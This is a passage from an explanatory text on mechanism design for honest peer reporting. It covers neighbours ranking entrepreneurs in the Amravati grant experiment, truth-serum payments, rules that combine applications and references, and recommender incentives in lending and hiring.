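The 1,345 owners were mostly tailors, food sellers, hairdressers and shopkeepers. The researchers sorted them into 274 groups, usually of five people who lived close together. Each person ranked everyone in the group, herself included, by how much a grant of $100, or 6,000 rupees, would raise their monthly profits. Competence here means the ability to turn extra money into extra profit, so the owner of the largest shop would not necessarily rank first.

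A lottery then gave the grant to a third of the owners. Because the winners were chosen at random, the difference between winners' and losers' later earnings shows the grant's effect. The table gives the monthly return on the grant, with owners grouped by the average rank their neighbours gave them.

| Neighbours' ranking | Return in household income | Return in business profits |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 30.2% | 24.2% |
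| Middle third | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Bottom third | −7.5% | 2.5% |
| All owners | 9.4% | 11.4% |

The estimates for the lower two-thirds are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hussam and colleagues calculate that giving the grants to the highest-ranked owners would have roughly tripled the total return.

Averaging four neighbours' rankings predicted returns better than using only one, two or three, but adding the owner's ranking of herself made no clear difference. Groups also named the member they thought best informed, but that member's rankings were no more accurate than anyone else's.

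Boasting by owners probably doesn't explain much of the result. It could have distorted the findings because the researchers relied on owners to report their own profits. If a boastful owner exaggerated by the same percentage to her neighbours and to the researchers, neighbours who only repeated her boasts would seem well informed, and her gain from a grant would look larger than it was. But the rankings still predicted returns after the researchers accounted for each owner's initial income and profits.

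A lender could also predict returns from facts such as an owner's education, assets and past profits. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the experiment's main findings but found a coding error in the comparison between such predictions and the neighbours' rankings. In the correction Hussam and colleagues published in 2023, the top third by such facts earned 25.8 per cent a month in profits, slightly more than the neighbours' top third. The top third by a prediction that used both sources earned the most, at 37.8 per cent. However, the researchers fitted the formulas to the results of the same grants. A lender starting out would not have such results, and the neighbours made their predictions without them.

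### When a ranking could affect the lottery

The neighbours predicted returns with nothing at stake. They then ranked one another on income, assets and future profits, and half of the groups learned that whoever they ranked highest would get extra lottery tickets. The researchers compared these rankings with what each owner had reported in an earlier survey. With nothing at stake, an owner who was one percentile higher in the average ranking was 0.24 percentiles higher in the survey. With tickets at stake, the figure was 0.17, about 30 per cent lower.

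The researchers asked for rankings in two ways. In one, each person ordered the members of the group, so she could raise one neighbour only by lowering another. In the other, she said which fifth of the wider community each neighbour belonged to, and could put everyone in the top fifth. The first method lost about as much accuracy as the second, although it looks harder to abuse.

In groups that answered privately and without payment, people placed family members about 0.4 ranks higher than other neighbours, and close friends about 0.2 ranks higher. Hussam and colleagues see this favouritism as the main way people distorted their reports. But it doesn't explain the loss of accuracy well, because it was smaller when tickets were at stake than when nothing was. The difference was 0.32 ranks rather than 0.47 for family, and 0.06 rather than 0.34 for close friends.

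Another possible reason, which Hussam and colleagues mention, is that some participants may have moved poorer neighbours up the ranking to help them, because the extra tickets went to the people the group ranked as richest. That would make the rankings less accurate even if nobody favoured a relative.

### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

The scoring rules described earlier pay a forecaster once the outcome is known. The researchers could not use them for the main question, because nobody can observe what the same owner would have earned both with and without the grant. They instead used Witkowski and Parkes's Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a rule that compares people's answers with one another.

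Suppose Asha, Bina and Chitra each say whether Priya is a strong entrepreneur. Asha's payment takes four steps.

1. Asha answers yes or no.
2. She also predicts how likely another neighbour is to answer yes.
3. The rule takes Bina's prediction and shifts it up by 0.1 if Asha answered yes, or down by 0.1 if she answered no.
4. The quadratic scoring rule scores both Asha's own prediction and the shifted one against Chitra's answer. Asha receives the sum.

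Asha does best to predict honestly in the second step, as with any forecast under that scoring rule. Her yes or no matters because it should give information that Bina didn't have. Suppose Priya is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each neighbour's private impression of her is right 80 per cent of the time. A neighbour with a good impression then puts the probability that another neighbour will say yes at 0.68, and one with a bad impression puts it at 0.32.

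If Asha has a good impression, the next table shows where her answer moves Bina's prediction.

| Bina's prediction | True chance that Chitra says yes | After Asha says yes | After Asha says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

In both rows an honest yes brings the prediction closer to the truth, so it earns Asha more on average.

This makes honesty an equilibrium, but not the only one. If all three agreed to say yes and to predict that everyone would, each would score 1.99, compared with an average of 1.58 for honest answers. The rule only compares answers with one another, so it can reward participants for agreeing on a false answer. In Amravati, participants answered behind privacy screens, which made such an agreement harder.

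The researchers didn't explain the formula. They told people that those who reported what they believed would earn about 100 rupees extra on average, two-thirds of a day's wage. An earlier field test, *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), found that honest answers did maximise people's expected payment, given what they believed about others. Still, the Amravati experiment shows only how people respond when someone they trust tells them that honesty pays, not what they would do after years of experience with the rule.

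### What payments and publicity restored

Some groups received these payments and others received a flat fee. In some groups, members also had to show their rankings to one another after each question. The table gives the accuracy of the average ranking by neighbours, on the same scale as the 0.24 and 0.17 above.

| | Nothing at stake | Tickets at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Private, no payment for honesty | 0.15 | 0.12 |
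| Public, no payment for honesty | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Private, with payment | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Public, with payment | 0.21 | 0.16 |

With tickets at stake, payments more than doubled accuracy in private groups, while publicity alone added almost nothing. Averaged over public and private groups, the stakes cut accuracy from 0.24 to 0.13 without payments, and payments raised it to 0.22, restoring about three-quarters of the loss. But each combination of conditions had only about 34 groups, and the average effect of payments was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

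Ranking people in public helped only when nothing was at stake. Hussam and colleagues suggest that publicity pushes people to be fair, because a neighbour can see if they rank him unfairly, but also to favour relatives, because a cousin can see if they fail to help her. Both pressures grow when a grant depends on the rankings.

The payments worked, but the temptation to lie was fairly weak. In a group of five with one winner, an extra ticket raised a person's chance of winning from 20 to 20.8 per cent, a gain worth about 48 rupees. Participants didn't know how many tickets were involved and may have imagined more. If the ranking alone decided who got the 6,000 rupees, a lie for a relative would be worth much more, and a payment of 100 rupees might not prevent it.

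Neither payments nor publicity made people more accurate about themselves. In private groups without payment, self-rankings were somewhat more accurate than the neighbours' average, scoring 0.21 with nothing at stake and 0.16 with tickets at stake. But with both payment and tickets at stake, the neighbours scored 0.26 and the self-rankings only about 0.09. A lender who can pay for honest answers therefore has good reason to ask the neighbours.

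### Choosing the best candidate from applications and references

Some prizes don't allow for such payments. An employer choosing which of several colleagues to promote, for example, may have only their statements about themselves and one another. Baumann studies this case in *Self-Ratings and Peer Review* (2018). Every candidate wants the prize and knows her own competence and that of her neighbours in a network. She submits a number for her own competence (her application) and one for each neighbour's (a reference). She can misstate each number by at most b, perhaps because she has to support it with evidence.

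Suppose competence runs from 0 to 1 and b is 0.2. Three candidates who all know one another have competences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.3. Applications alone can't identify the best candidate, because the first two can both claim 1. References alone fail when everyone is weak. With competences of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, for example, rivals could give each candidate a reference of 0.

Baumann's rule combines the two. The highest application wins, but if several candidates claim the maximum, the prize goes to the one whose worst reference is highest. In the first example, nobody can lower the best candidate's reference below 0.75, but she can lower her closest rival's to 0.65. Among the three weak candidates, the best can claim 0.35 and the others at most 0.30. The best candidate wins in every equilibrium, even though everyone may exaggerate.

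The method depends on every candidate having the same limit on how much they can exaggerate. If a candidate with a competence of 0.5 could exaggerate by 0.4 and one with 0.7 by only 0.1, the weaker candidate would claim 0.9 and beat the stronger candidate, who would claim only 0.8.

It also depends on who knows whom. Suppose the 0.95 and 0.85 candidates don't know each other, and both know only the 0.3 candidate. Both claim 1, so the 0.3 candidate's references determine who wins. He can claim at most 0.5 for himself and has no chance of winning, so he loses nothing by swapping their scores in his references. The 0.85 candidate then wins, and this too is an equilibrium.

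Baumann removes such cases by assuming that people lie only when it improves their own chances, so the hopeless candidate tells the truth. But a candidate who is sure to win would also tell the truth, and a rival could then overtake her by exaggerating. Baumann therefore adds the condition that, to win, a candidate must either contradict a neighbour or report figures that prove she is better than all her neighbours. The next table shows when the best candidate is certain to win.

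| Who knows whom | Does the best candidate win in every equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows everyone | Yes, under the simple rule |
| One or more candidates know everyone, and the rest form separate circles in which all know one another | Yes, under the extended rule, if people lie only when it helps them |
| One of five candidates knows everyone, and the other four form a ring in which each knows the two beside her | No, not even under the extended rule |

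The extended rule works for a star, in which the four outer candidates know only the centre. The third network has more links than a star, so more knowledge can make the choice worse. In the ring, two candidates who don't know each other can tie, and the best candidate then wins only half the time. Their neighbours give false references because each thinks she might be in such a tie.

The groups in Amravati resemble the first row, since nearly everyone could identify everyone else and most visited one another often. But Baumann's candidates know their neighbours' competence exactly, while the real neighbours' rankings were only loosely related to the facts. One mistaken reference could make the best candidate lose under a rule based on the worst reference, whereas averaging four opinions would reduce the mistake's effect. Baumann's candidates also care only about winning, so they have no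 reason to lie to help a relative.

### Recommenders who answer for the result

A recommender who isn't competing for the prize may still favour someone who is. *Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations* (Câmara, Jia and Raffiee, 2022) models an adviser who can recommend a candidate to a firm. The firm doesn't know how much the adviser favours the candidate, and the adviser doesn't know how good the firm's alternative is. If the firm hires on his recommendation, his reputation later rises or falls with the quality of the hire.

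In a simple version, the adviser values getting his candidate hired at 2, gains a further 1 if the hire proves good and loses 5 if not. He does best to recommend anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of being good, even if the firm would want 80 per cent. If the candidate can't get the job without his recommendation, a strong rival makes the firm less likely to hire the candidate, but this reduces the adviser's chances of gaining and of losing in the same proportion, because a claim that nobody acts on is never tested, as in the Confidence Game. Competition therefore makes a false recommendation less likely to succeed but no less attractive to him.

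A lender can set the rewards more precisely. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021) design payments for people who estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Suppose the lender makes a loan only if the estimate is above 0.6, and then uses the quadratic scoring rule to pay the recommender. A recommender who believes the chance is 0.5 earns nothing by reporting 0.5, because no loan is made. If she reports 0.61, the borrower gets the loan and she earns 0.74 on average.

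York and colleagues solve this with a scoring rule under which an honest recommender expects the lowest score when her belief is exactly at the lender's threshold. One simple way to do this is to subtract from her score the score that a report of 0.6 would have earned. The recommender whose belief is 0.5 now loses 0.002 on average by reporting 0.61, and one who honestly reports 0.8 gains 0.04 on average.

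If the lender can't fund every good borrower, a recommender might still distort her reports to steer money towards a loan that pays her more. York and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism for this case. The recommender earns more when borrowers repay, but is charged for the effect of her reports on who gets a loan.

These payments depend on repayment, so neighbours can't profit by agreeing on a false answer, as they could under the rule used in Amravati. But the lender has to wait to see whether borrowers repay, and learns nothing about people it turned down. York and colleagues also assume that recommenders aren't applying for loans themselves and care only about their payment.

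### When the number of neighbours matters

Peer reports can also be unfair even when nobody lies. In *Strategic Evidence Disclosure in Networks and Equilibrium Discrimination*, Baumann and Dutta (2023) consider candidates who may hold proof of their own quality or a neighbour's, which they can withhold but not forge. In one equilibrium, candidates show good evidence about themselves and bad evidence about their neighbours, and withhold the rest.

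Silence then means different things for different people. Suppose 75 per cent of candidates are good, and each person who could have proof about a candidate has it with probability 0.5. If no evidence about a candidate with d neighbours appears, she is either good and without proof, or bad and lucky that none of her neighbours has any. The probability that she is good is

(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5ᵈ)

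If no neighbour exposes a candidate, the probability that she is good is 0.75 with one neighbour and 0.92 with three, because more people could have exposed her and didn't. An employer who has no evidence about either of two equally able candidates will therefore prefer the one with more connections. But a bad candidate with many neighbours is also more likely to have one who can expose her. On balance, connections help when good candidates are common or proof is rare, and hurt when proof is plentiful.

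In another equilibrium, the employer assumes that anyone who exposes a neighbour is bad herself, unless there is proof that she is good. Candidates then keep quiet about one another, and connections don't affect anyone's chances. But the employer no longer hears about bad candidates from the people who know them.
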